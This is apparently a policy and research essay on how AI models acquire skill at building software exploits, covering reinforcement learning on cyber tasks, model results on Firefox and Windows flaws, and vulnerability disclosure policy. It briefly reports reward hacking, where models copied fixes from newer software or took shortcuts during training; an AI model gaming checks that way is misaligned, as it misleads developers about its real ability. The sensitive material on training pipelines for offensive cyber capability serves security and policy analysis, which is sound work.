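Most of these gains look much larger than the one Chen and colleagues got from archived exploits, although the tests differ too much to compare directly. The last two rows measure the ability to repair flaws. Someone who can repair a flaw has probably understood it, but may not be able to exploit it.

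Much of the improvement also came from stronger models. Xiaomi's small model had already reached 31.3% before reinforcement learning, after fine-tuning on examples that a larger Xiaomi model had generated, including 11 billion tokens of cybersecurity material. The 1,000 tasks therefore account for only about the last 16 percentage points.

A model may not be able to apply what it learns from this training to unfamiliar types of weakness. Normann and colleagues deliberately left out one type, in which a user can escape from a container by misusing Docker, a program that manages containers. The trained model exploited this weakness in only 2 of 10 attempts within the normal limit, and all of its failures were on this weakness. Gemma 4 31B, a general-purpose model nearly eight times larger, succeeded in all 10 attempts without the special training.

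Models can sometimes produce training data without running any code. In *Cyber-Zero* (2025), one model attempts a puzzle while another, which has seen a published solution, invents the computer's responses. Zhuo and colleagues report that training on 9,464 of these simulated attempts brought the 32-billion-parameter model to 33.4%, slightly above the 31.9% they got with real attempts. They used only about a twentieth as many real attempts, which suggests that each one is more useful for training, but the simulation worked well for puzzles that somebody had already solved and explained.

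### The price of a success

If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, a developer needs 1/*p* attempts on average to get one success, so

average cost of a verified example = *c*/*p*

If each attempt costs $1 and 2% succeed, a verified example costs $50 on average, and a thousand cost $50,000. If training raises the success rate to 20%, the next thousand cost $5,000. Each round of training can make the examples for the next round cheaper, as long as the tasks stay about equally hard.

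Prices vary enormously with the task. Chen and colleagues cite a project in which Anthropic and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, spent about $4,000 on hundreds of runs and got two successful exploits, or $2,000 each. Normann and colleagues trained a model that takes over one of their test machines for about a fifth of a cent, roughly a million times less. The loop can therefore produce easy examples in bulk, but reliable exploits for well-defended software remain expensive.

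Large developers can afford many attempts. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for its largest model, and 4% of the tasks were in cybersecurity. If those tasks cost as much on average as the others, they cost about $100,000 in total.

### Tasks the model never solves

Reinforcement learning needs at least one success to learn from. With 64 independent attempts at each task, the formula for repeated tries gives:

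| Chance of success per attempt | Share of tasks with at least one success |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1 − 0.95⁶⁴ ≈ 96% |
| 0.1% | 1 − 0.999⁶⁴ ≈ 6% |

If every attempt in a group fails, the average reward and every *A*ᵢ are 0, so the model learns nothing about which choices were better. Xiaomi discards these groups and those in which every attempt succeeds, which also give no basis for comparison.

A weak model gets almost no training signal from hard tasks, and adding more tasks of the same difficulty does not change the proportion that are useful. At $1 an attempt and a 0.1% success rate, each success costs $1,000 on average. If the success rate is zero, more attempts will not produce any.

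Some tasks are easier for a model than others, so even a weak model can usually solve something, but its successes are mostly on the easy tasks. Zhuo and colleagues' two large models together solved only 274 of the 658 puzzles, despite repeated attempts, so the other 384 contributed nothing to the training.

Hints can help a model reach its first successful solutions. Zhuo and colleagues found published solutions for 150 of their puzzles, removed the answers, and showed the rest to the models. The share of all puzzles that one 14-billion-parameter model solved rose from 12.9% to 21.1%. The researchers then deleted the hints from the records so that models trained on them would learn to work without help. Public write-ups may therefore be more valuable for helping a model first succeed than as training text.

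A stronger model's successes serve the same purpose. Normann and colleagues used them before reinforcement learning because their small model needed to succeed occasionally before it could improve. The stronger model they used has open weights, so this approach is practical for anyone behind the frontier. Developers whose own model is already the best available have no stronger model to learn from, so they have to start with tasks their model can sometimes solve and work up to harder ones. The base model's ability therefore limits how much they can gain from the loop.

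### Crashes and loopholes

An input that crashes a program usually needs much more work to become a working exploit. To take control of the program, an attacker often has to direct the memory error precisely and get past several protections. Xiaomi's two flagship models scored about the same on a corrected version of CyberGym, which tests whether a model can cause a crash. The smaller model, Flash, scored 95.1% and the larger one, Pro, scored 94.0%. On ExploitGym, which requires working exploits, Flash scored 6.0% and Pro 17.8%.

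This limitation comes from the tasks Xiaomi chose, since programs can check complete exploits too. Normann and colleagues put a random secret in a file that only an administrator can read, and a model proves it has taken control by reading it. But such checks don't measure partial progress. A model that completes nine steps of a ten-step attack gets the same score as one that does nothing, so the loop is most likely to produce no signal on long attacks.

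Models also learn to satisfy the check without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In ordinary programming tasks, Xiaomi's models sometimes downloaded a newer version of the software and copied the fix. The company cut off network access, removed leftover files that gave away answers, and had another agent search for loopholes until it found no more. Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts in the final training runs. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai, the model's developer, also took precautions, trusting an automatic grader only if it accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one.

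Some bad habits are harder to detect. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) criticises training on successful capture-the-flag attempts because the flag confirms only the result, and nobody examines how the model reached it. When Normann and colleagues gave their model a bonus for finishing in fewer steps, it began trying familiar exploits before looking at the machine. With further training, its success rate on unfamiliar machines fell from 90% to 75%, although it still did well in training.

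An unexpected way into a real system is as useful to an attacker as the intended one. Only shortcuts that depend on a quirk of the practice environment are useless elsewhere. These shortcuts make the training data less useful and the environments more expensive to build, but models have still improved on tests they did not train on.

### Why laboratories are slower

A biologist can also propose a change, test it and keep the result, but each test takes much longer than running code. In a plaque assay, a standard way to count infectious virus particles, the virus must spread through a layer of cells before the damage is visible, which takes about two days to two weeks depending on the virus. Every test also uses up cells and materials, and work on dangerous pathogens needs trained staff and a secure laboratory.

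Results of biological experiments also vary between repeats. If the random error in one measurement is *σ*, the error in the average of *n* independent measurements is *σ*/√*n*, so halving the error takes four times as many measurements. A crash check can also be wrong, but repeating it takes very little time or computing power.

Some assays do produce data in bulk. In 2020 Tyler Starr, Allison Greaney and colleagues measured how nearly all 3,819 possible single changes to one part of the coronavirus's spike protein affected its binding to human cells. They displayed the protein fragment on yeast, so they did not need the live virus. But binding is only one of many factors in how a virus spreads. The measurements that worry biosecurity researchers most are much harder to collect, which may be why Wei and colleagues found so few measurements of virulence.

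Automated laboratories may narrow the difference. Robots can run many experiments at once, work through the night and make fewer handling errors, and an AI system can choose the next experiments as soon as results arrive. Automation should help most with tests on isolated proteins or harmless substitutes. It cannot make cells grow much faster, and studies of how a disease spreads between animals will remain slow. An accurate computer simulation would remove the delay by making biological checks as quick as testing whether a program crashes, but its developers would first need many laboratory measurements to build and validate it.

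## Exploit skill from general coding and published fixes

A model learns nothing from practice targets it never beats, so it needs some attacking skill before it can learn from them. The public exploit archives are the obvious source of that skill. If the dependence condition holds in cyber, a model that had learned nothing from the archives should be a poor attacker. It could still attack well if ordinary programming skill carries over to hacking, or if it can look up what it needs to know about a flaw during the attack.

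### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, on 7 April 2026. The company at first gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers, so that they could start fixing flaws before other models caught up. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to find or exploit vulnerabilities. They attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision, and say the same improvements made the model better at both fixing and exploiting vulnerabilities.

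The change from earlier models was abrupt. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts to exploit flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs the programs in web pages. In a rerun of the experiment, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic also runs its models against about a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst crash they cause on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched programs.

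Coding skill plausibly carries over to finding vulnerabilities, because the model works much like a programmer looking for the cause of a crash. Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in a sealed container and give the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code, guesses where a mistake might be, runs the program to check, adds debugging code if needed, and tries again.

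Many of the flaws the model found were new, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The model cannot have learned about those flaws from an archive, but it may have learned general techniques there. Some evidence on techniques comes from Heelan's *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, in which general-purpose models wrote exploits for a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine. Heelan had never seen the approach OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took to the hardest version of the task and could not find it written down online, but suspects professional exploit developers know it.

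The model's general training data presumably included exploit code and practice-puzzle write-ups, which weakens Anthropic's account as evidence that exploit skill doesn't depend on such material. A direct test would be to remove all of it from the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did with dual-use biology, then train a strong coding model and measure its exploit skill. Anthropic's results show that a model can gain this skill without its developer aiming for it, but not how much of the skill would remain without any security text.

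### What Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to do

Z.ai announced the open-weight model GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai specifically trained the model to get better at finding vulnerabilities, by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. GLM-5.3 therefore doesn't appear to be a second case of unplanned hacking skill, although Z.ai titled its announcement "GLM-5.3: Frontier Coding with Emergent Cyber Capabilities". Researchers usually call an ability emergent if it appears without anyone training for it.

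Both accounts are largely right, because they address different questions. Z.ai's post, as quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), states that the model has the same base as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and that "every gain comes from post-training". A base model is the result of the main phase of training on text, and post-training is everything after that, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Z.ai's statement therefore identifies the stage at which GLM-5.3 improved, and that stage can include practice on cyber tasks.

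GLM-5.3's exploit skill came partly from deliberate security training. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai added data and environments that rewarded the model for finding security flaws, but had not planned how much the model would improve at exploiting them. Z.ai's own model card, *GLM-5.3*, is consistent with this. It says cyber capability "developed faster than we expected", with the largest gains in the later stages of exploitation. Some of the training tasks seem to have rewarded exploitation as well, so the improvement may not have been purely a by-product of training the model to find flaws. Z.ai has not disclosed the training data, so outsiders can't tell what share of it concerned security.

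Most of the training Z.ai has described is general. In a passage that Constellation Research quotes, the company says it moved its training environments towards tasks that resemble "real units of expert work" in engineering and research. In one task, the model had to find out why a machine-learning system was training slowly, fix the problem and prove that the results had not got worse. Z.ai also divided records of long attempts into shorter segments so that the model could learn from them. When Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss to hack, they found that it most lacked persistence on long tasks.

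The base model was already strong in code. *GLM-5* (Zeng, Lv et al., 2026) describes how Z.ai trained an earlier model in the series on 27 trillion tokens, prioritizing code and reasoning early on, and then on long records of agents at work. Z.ai also cites that report for GLM-5.3, though the details may have changed between versions.

Reports differ on the model's size. The released files contain 753 billion parameters, of which the model uses about 40 billion for each token. Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie gave the figure as 743 billion, according to KrASIA. He may have left out an extra layer in the files that only speeds up text generation, since one layer of this model holds roughly ten billion parameters. The third figure, 320 billion, is for GLM-5.3-Flash, the separate, smaller model on which Cantina built apex-flash-1.

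### Does general coding skill explain the gain?

Z.ai's test results allow a rough check, because they include Kimi K3, an open-weight model from another Chinese company, Moonshot. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are about equally good at ordinary programming on two of the tests:

| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | Command-line tasks | 81.0% | 88.2% | 88.3% |
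| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 46.2% | 66.9% | 67.5% |
| CyberGym | Triggering known flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 80.0% |
| ExploitBench | Progress towards exploiting 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 24.4% | 54.4% | 32.2% |
| ExploitGym, 2 hours | Exploits built, out of 869 tasks | 29 | 105 | 36 |
| ExploitGym, 6 hours | The same | 39 | 130 | 70 |

GLM-5.3 exploits flaws better than Kimi K3 even though their general coding skill is similar, so coding skill isn't all that matters. Part of the gap on ExploitGym comes from speed. Z.ai adjusted the time limits to each model's normal output speed, and GLM-5.3 is nearly three times as fast as Kimi K3, so it got much more done in two hours. With six hours, its lead shrank from about three times as many exploits to less than twice as many. But GLM-5.3 was also well ahead on ExploitBench, which limits the number of steps rather than the time.

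The most likely explanation is that Z.ai's cyber tasks added a good deal to what the model could already do as a programmer. This evidence is only suggestive, because Z.ai ran the exploit tests itself and GLM-5.3 may be a better programmer in ways the two coding tests miss. It counts against the view that exploit skill simply follows from coding skill, but it doesn't support the idea that exploit skill depends on exploit archives, because developers can build such practice tasks without them.

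Others have confirmed that the skill is real. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits without help. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for cyber capability. It reached the public less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. That is in line with the lag of four to seven months that the UK's AI Security Institute measured for GLM-5.2 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

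### Reading about a flaw during the attack

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Richard Fang, Rohan Bindu, Akul Gupta and Daniel Kang ran an early test of how much having a vulnerability's description helps a model exploit it. ("One-day" here means the same as N-day.) They gave GPT-4, then one of the best models available, a simple harness and 15 known vulnerabilities in real software. With the CVE description and up to five tries at each, GPT-4 exploited 13 (87%). Without the description, it exploited one (7%). GPT-3.5 and eight open-weight models exploited none even with the description.

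Eleven of the 15 vulnerabilities became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and the model exploited nine of those, so memory can't explain most of its success. But the harness let GPT-4 search the web, and the security researcher Chris Rohlf objected that exploits for many of these flaws were already online, so the model may have found them rather than worked them out. If Rohlf is right, the experiment is better evidence that models could use public exploits than that they could write their own.

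The CyberGym benchmark avoids this problem because a program checks whether the model's input triggers a particular flaw. Its tasks come in four levels that differ in how much information the model gets. According to noze, GPT-4.1 triggered 3.45% of the flaws with only the source code, 9.36% when it also had a short description, and 17.12% at the level with the most information, which includes details of the original crash and the fix itself. The model's parameters were the same each time, so the added information alone made it about five times as successful, though it still failed at more than four-fifths of the tasks even when given the fix.

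### Exploits from fixes

A published fix is often the most useful thing an attacker can read, but working back from it to the flaw used to be slow and require specialists. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* that the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant fix, and that attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of the 25 N-days in a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant.

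Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, tested how much of this work models could do on 18 security fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine. Each model got the changed lines of code, the name of the component, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the engine from before and after the fix. The researchers removed Mozilla's test for the flaw, withheld the advisory and the original bug report, and cut off internet access. The model first had to crash the old version but not the new one. Starting from a successful crash, it then had to read a secret from a file that web code should never reach.

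They repeated the experiment with 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft does not publish the source code, so the models had to work from compiled programs, an automatic reconstruction of the code, a list of the functions that had changed, and Microsoft's short advisory. All 21 dated from after the models' training data ended. A model succeeded if it got from an ordinary account to full control of the machine.

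The results for Anthropic's two strongest models at the time were:

| Model | Firefox crashes (of 18) | Firefox exploits | Windows crashes (of 21) | Windows full control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 | 18 | 8 |

Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. The eight Windows exploit chains cost $15,700, or roughly $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated 14 of the Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of them and gained full control through one rated unlikely.

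Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview were fairly close at causing crashes, but Mythos Preview was far better at turning a crash into an exploit. Opus 4.8 got several pieces of a Windows exploit to work but couldn't combine them. Both models had the same information about these particular flaws, so a shortage of such data can't explain the gap. Mythos Preview's advantage came from its training.

The Firefox half of the study was easier than a real attack. The researchers used the JavaScript engine without the rest of the browser's protections, so an attacker would have needed further exploits to do much harm to a user. The researchers also turned off the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its public models. A real attacker would also have to find vulnerable targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

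### Epoch AI's attack on Firefox

The research organisation Epoch AI later tried something closer to a real attack, using a model anyone can download. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how the team had GLM-5.3 attack the complete Firefox browser. The model could use only what was public when each version came out, including fixes that Mozilla had published in its source code but not yet sent to users. It had to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking anything.

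GLM-5.3 managed this for all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. It had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest success took 12 hours. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing. According to Ament and colleagues, the same kind of attack could steal saved passwords and the cookies that keep people logged in to websites.

The $1,000 figure leaves out much of the spending. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, or at least $17,000 for each of the six versions, including preliminary tests and experiments to build a realistic offline copy of the attack environment. An attacker who had learned from others' mistakes might spend much less on preparation and would only have to do it once, so $1,000 is a fair estimate of the cost of attacking the next version, but not of starting from nothing. Ament and colleagues wanted to imitate an unsophisticated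 hacker with limited resources, but such a hacker would probably struggle to plan the preparation or pay for it.

The published fixes were not enough by themselves. In one attempt, GLM-5.3 used an upcoming fix to work out how to read and change memory inside the browser, but Firefox's other protections still kept it from reaching the file. The model diagnosed crashes, dropped approaches that failed and added more stages until the attack worked. All the attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a separate, unpublished vulnerability. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October.

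That second vulnerability makes the result harder to interpret. The attacks needed something that public data did not contain, which supports the scarcity condition, but someone using an ordinary open-weight model found it when they went looking. The six successes are also not independent evidence, because the same flaw worked on several versions. Ament and colleagues expect its removal to make future attacks of this kind harder, and repeating the experiment on later versions would show by how much.

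Similar attacks on Google Chrome failed, although Epoch AI spent around $100,000 on computing for those too. This is the clearest case so far in which an attacker with a capable model failed despite having access to public fixes and a large budget. The obstacle was either Chrome's defences or the model's limited skill. Ament and colleagues are not very reassured by the failure, since better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

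Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 as it was. Nobody had to collect exploits, fine-tune the model or build a specialist.

### Why neither source can be closed

A software company can't give its users a fix without also making it available to attackers, who can install the same update. The Windows results suggest that the best models can often work from a compiled update without the source code. Developers can hide a fix until it ships or ship it sooner, which changes how long attackers have to use the information, but attackers still get it.

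The effect of faster exploit building is easy to work out. If a fix reaches users *G* days after it becomes public, and an attacker needs *E* days to build an exploit from it, then

days in which the attacker can use the exploit = *G* − *E*

or none if *E* is larger than *G*. For the 18 Firefox fixes in Anthropic's study, the median wait before a release was 19 days. An attacker who needed a month, as most did in Mandiant's 2020 analysis, would have been too late for a typical one. With two days, the longest that Epoch AI allowed, the attacker has 17. Mozilla now releases updates weekly, and even a seven-day wait would leave five days, plus however long people take to restart their browsers.

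The other source of exploit skill is general coding ability, which developers can't filter out of a model without ruining it for its main use. To remove exploit skill, a developer would have to remove the model's ability to follow unfamiliar code, find out why a program crashes and keep at a problem for hours, which are abilities customers pay for. Viral proteins are easier to filter out of a biological model, as Maiwald and colleagues did, because they are a distinct body of data that most users can do without.

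A developer could use a narrower filter that removes exploit code and security write-ups but keeps ordinary programming, and could also leave cyber tasks out of post-training. Comparing GLM-5.3 with Kimi K3 suggests that leaving out those tasks would make a model weaker at exploitation. But Mythos Preview became far better at exploitation than its predecessors even though such tasks were not an explicit aim, so this approach might only delay the skill by about one model generation. It would also make the model worse at finding and fixing flaws, which many developers want cyber training to improve.

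### Is there anything similar in biology?

General skill has not yet replaced specific data in biological sequence models, since even Maiwald and colleagues' largest models could not make up for the missing viral data. Coding skill can make up for more missing data, partly because a programmer can test a guess by running the program, whereas testing a guess about a virus requires an experiment. Better coding agents will make it easier to run and fine-tune biological models, and so to use existing biological data, but they won't create new data.

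O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use biology abstracts much as GPT-4 used CVE descriptions, so looking things up has a close counterpart in biology. But most of the functional data that Bloomfield and colleagues want to guard cannot be looked up.

It is harder to find a biological equivalent of a software fix that reveals the flaw it repairs, though some defensive research comes close. In 2012 two teams published work on mutations that let H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters of publication argued that the results would help health officials recognise dangerous strains in the wild, but anyone who wanted to make such a strain could read the same papers. A US advisory board first asked the teams to leave out key details, then changed its position after they revised the papers. Mozilla has to release the changed code to distribute a fix, but health officials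 can distribute a vaccine without publishing which mutations would make the virus more dangerous, so the board could at least consider withholding those details.

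## Whether exploit data could be withheld

Mozilla has to publish a fix to ship it, but security researchers publish exploits by choice and could in principle stop. Withholding exploit data would depend on thousands of unconnected people and companies, many of whom believe that publishing makes software safer.

### Why researchers publish

The alternative to coordinated disclosure is full disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw releases everything at once, whether or not a fix exists. Researchers have argued about the two since the 1990s, but mostly about timing, since hardly anyone in the field wants to keep flaws secret for good. In *Dragon tails*, Scott, Brackett and colleagues (2022) note that some of today's champions of coordinated disclosure were once openly hostile to reports from outsiders.

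Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra, writing for the LSE Business Review, explain why researchers can't simply tell only defenders about a flaw. It is often unclear who counts as a defender, and secrets leak once many people share them. Fixes take a long time to reach every system, and some attackers may have found the flaw already.

Defenders also use what researchers publish. An organisation needs to know that a fix exists before it can install it, and what a flaw lets an attacker do before it can decide how urgent the fix is. Exploits let its staff test whether their systems are vulnerable and whether the fix worked. They also show what an attack looks like, and *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) describes a way to turn public proofs of concept into rules that search a network's logs for signs of one. Of the 45 CVEs in its evaluation, 37 already had a detection rule in at least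 one of three public collections. For 33 of those, the first rule appeared a median of 22 days after a proof of concept became public.

Publication also puts pressure on vendors. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, cites evidence that disclosure by outsiders makes companies release patches much faster. A deadline for fixing a flaw is a credible threat only if the finder is willing to publish.

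### What publication does to attacks

Attacks on a flaw can multiply once it is public. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* cites a study by Bilge and Dumitras of 18 flaws that attackers used before disclosure. The volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000 after disclosure. But attackers had already been using these flaws for 312 days on average, so secrecy had not protected the first victims.

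Releasing a fix can also attract attacks. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (2006), Arora, Nandkumar and Telang found that patching a previously secret flaw caused a spike in attacks, which then gradually declined, while patching an already public flaw reduced attacks.

Ransbotham and Mitra compared the two kinds of disclosure using 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. Full disclosure made attacks start sooner and spread further, but they ended sooner, and the total number of attacks was about the same. The researchers take the earlier end as a sign that defenders responded faster.

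Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7*, written with Kenna Security, gives less support to early publication. It covers CVEs from 2017 to 2020 at nearly 500 organisations. When exploit code came out before the patch, attacks began an average of 98 days earlier. The organisations took an average of 63 days to fix these flaws, compared with 53 for the others, and detection rules also arrived later. Early publication doesn't seem to have made customers install patches faster, though it may still make vendors write them faster.

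Among exploited flaws, Cyentia also found nearly 15 times as much attack activity against those with public exploit code as against those without it. Some of that difference would probably exist anyway, because researchers and attackers both concentrate on widely used products.

A recent study suggests that more disclosure does not always bring more attacks. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to 12 launch partners in April 2026, and IBM joined in May. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared these 13 firms with 26 other large firms outside China. The Glasswing firms' disclosures and the number of their flaws with public exploit code both rose by at least two-thirds, but the number that attackers exploited within three months stayed at about 6.5 a month. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the flaws they expect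 to gain the most from.

The numbers are small, and Mosk notes that they rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise. The comparison also stops with flaws published in May 2026, so it mostly predates GLM-5.3. If attackers' capacity was the constraint, a cheap model that builds exploits could increase that capacity.

This evidence makes a fair case for waiting until a fix exists before releasing exploit code, as coordinated disclosure already requires. The case for never releasing it is much weaker.

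### Attempts at restriction

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement under which about 40 countries coordinate export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. In 2013, after reports that repressive governments were using Western surveillance software against dissidents, its members added controls related to "intrusion software". These controls covered products that operate such software and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself (Hinck 2018, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*).

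The US Commerce Department published its proposed version of the controls in the Federal Register (2015). Exporters would have had to submit a letter explaining what each product could do. Officials said sending an exploit abroad, or even giving it to a foreign national, might require a licence. Security companies and researchers objected that the controls covered proofs of concept and ordinary security products, and the department withdrew the proposal. In December 2017 US negotiators won exemptions for vulnerability disclosure and for responding to cyber incidents. A narrower US rule took effect in 2022, with broad exceptions for security work.

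US export rules generally do not cover published information, so even the 2015 proposal would not have restricted the free public archives. It would mainly have burdened researchers who shared exploits privately and given them a reason to publish instead.

GitHub could remove exploit code without waiting for any government. In March 2021 it took down a proof of concept for ProxyLogon, a set of flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email server that Chinese state-sponsored hackers were already using. GitHub belongs to Microsoft, and the removal was widely criticized. The Hacker News (2021) describes that criticism as a direct cause of the policy revision that followed. GitHub's *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021) expressly permits research on exploits and malware, even where the material could also help attackers. It bars only using GitHub to directly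 support unlawful attacks that cause harm such as downtime or data loss. The policy lets GitHub interrupt an attack in progress, but it doesn't prevent anyone from getting exploit code to train a model.

China has gone furthest in restricting exploit data. Since September 2021, companies there have had to report flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours. Researchers may not publish tools that exploit flaws or give details to foreign organisations other than the vendor, according to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*. In December 2021 the ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months after the company failed to promptly report a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used software component. An Alibaba Cloud researcher had found the flaw and privately told Log4j's developers. Scott and colleagues point out that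 telling the developers privately was roughly what good practice required.

The rules reduced the supply of research less than many people expected. Scott and colleagues looked for a drop in disclosures across a range of vendors and open-source projects and found no large or consistent one. The rules also haven't kept flaws in Chinese products out of the public record. Mosk counted 2,099 published in the year to September 2026, 94% of which had a CVE number. Among flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026, 2.25% of those in Chinese firms' products had public exploit code, compared with 2.53% of those in large non-Chinese firms' products. The comparison is rough because the products differ, but it doesn't suggest that the ban has made exploits scarce, and people outside China can still publish them.

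The rules did change who learns of a flaw first. The ministry must pass reports to China's national cyber response centre, whose partners include an office of the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023, *Sleight of hand*). Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese groups were using more zero-days and called this a likely result of the rules, though it had less than a year of data. Data withheld from the public can still reach attackers if the organisation that collects it also serves them.

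### Shorter secrecy in response to AI

In November 2026 two organisations that report many vulnerabilities decided to keep them secret for less time. Silvanovich's *Policy and Disclosure* (2026) announced that Google's Project Zero will cut the time between reporting a flaw and publishing it from 90 days to 60 in February 2027, and to 30 in January 2028. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) lowers the company's limit from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January 2027.

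Both argue that if one model can find a flaw, another soon will. If attackers had, as an illustration, a 1% chance of finding the flaw on any day, they would have about a 26% chance of finding it within 30 days and a 60% chance within 90. Anthropic reports that rediscovery is becoming more common but does not give a rate.

A shorter deadline helps only if vendors can meet it. In Lbath and colleagues' sample of Zero Day Initiative advisories, the median fix took more than three months. At that speed, a 30-day limit would expose most flaws before vendors fixed them. Vendors told Project Zero that they might put its reports ahead of more serious ones, or stop trying to meet the deadline. Silvanovich therefore chose to reduce the limit in stages.

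A flaw may become known before any deadline for disclosing it. The computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy used AI agents to find a flaw before its fix was public, starting with only a rough idea of what the flaw was about. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes his conclusion that open-source projects will have to change how they respond to security problems. Writing for the software company Red Hat, Fox (2026) replies in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that AI's speed does not remove the need for a process built on people and trust.

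### Old data and new data

Nobody can recall the existing archives, because people around the world already have copies. Yassif says that removing public biological data is probably futile, and the same applies to exploit data. An old exploit becomes less useful to attackers as people install the fix, but it remains useful for training because it still shows how that type of attack works.

New material can be delayed, but this barely affects training. Mosk's figures imply that people published exploit code for about 4,700 of the vulnerabilities disclosed between January 2024 and March 2026, or nearly six a day. If researchers held back *r* exploits a day for *D* days each, then

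exploits missing from the public record at any time = *r* × *D*

A 30-day wait would withhold exploits for about 170 CVEs, and a 90-day wait would withhold them for about 510. The collections Mosk used cover 16,801 CVEs, so someone training a model on them would lose roughly 1% of the examples with the shorter wait or 3% with the longer one. Even if the rate at which exploits are published has since doubled, the loss would be small.

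Delays can still protect users from attacks on particular flaws, but they have drawbacks for defenders. Ament and colleagues, who turned public fixes into attacks on Firefox in an experiment, advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship. But open-source projects rely on outsiders to review changes, so a private fix gets less checking and is more likely to be incomplete. Ament and colleagues also suggest not fixing several flaws at once if attackers could combine them, which leaves some of those flaws open for longer.

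Researchers can also hold back technical details after a fix is out. Anthropic will wait 30 days, down from 45, while Project Zero has dropped its 30-day wait. Silvanovich argues that attackers can now work out the details from a patch almost immediately, so waiting creates a false sense of secrecy. The argument is convincing for attackers who have a capable model and the skill to use it. Other attackers still copy published code, as they did with React2Shell, and a short wait protects users from them. But during the wait, defenders have no public exploit they can use to test their systems or write detection rules.

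Faster updates shorten the time in which attackers can use what they learn, without withholding any data. Cyentia found that organisations fixed half of their Google and Microsoft vulnerabilities in about 22 days, but took roughly 900 days to do the same for Linux and SAP, a maker of business software. Some of the systems that are slow to be updated run operations that an organisation can't easily stop, and installing updates with less testing risks breaking them.

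### Guarding what is still scarce

Controls are more likely to work on data that is not yet public. The owners of exploit chains for up-to-date devices already try to keep them secret, but do not always succeed. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published exploits stolen from the US National Security Agency, and the WannaCry attackers used one of them. Governments also build their own stocks. Cary and Del Rosso found that 151 Chinese companies supply the Ministry of State Security with at least 1,955 vulnerabilities a year. Better security at brokers and agencies would help keep chains from criminals but do little to slow a state that trains its own specialist.

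Full records of intrusions might teach a model how to choose its next step, recover from failure and avoid notice. Victims already keep these records private, so withholding them would mostly mean continuing that practice. Developers can partly replace them by recording models as they attack cyber ranges, though the users and defenders in these simulated networks are less realistic. How much real records would add to such training is unknown. Defenders benefit from sharing real records because one company's intrusion can help another recognise the same attacker, so sharing them within vetted groups makes more sense than complete secrecy.

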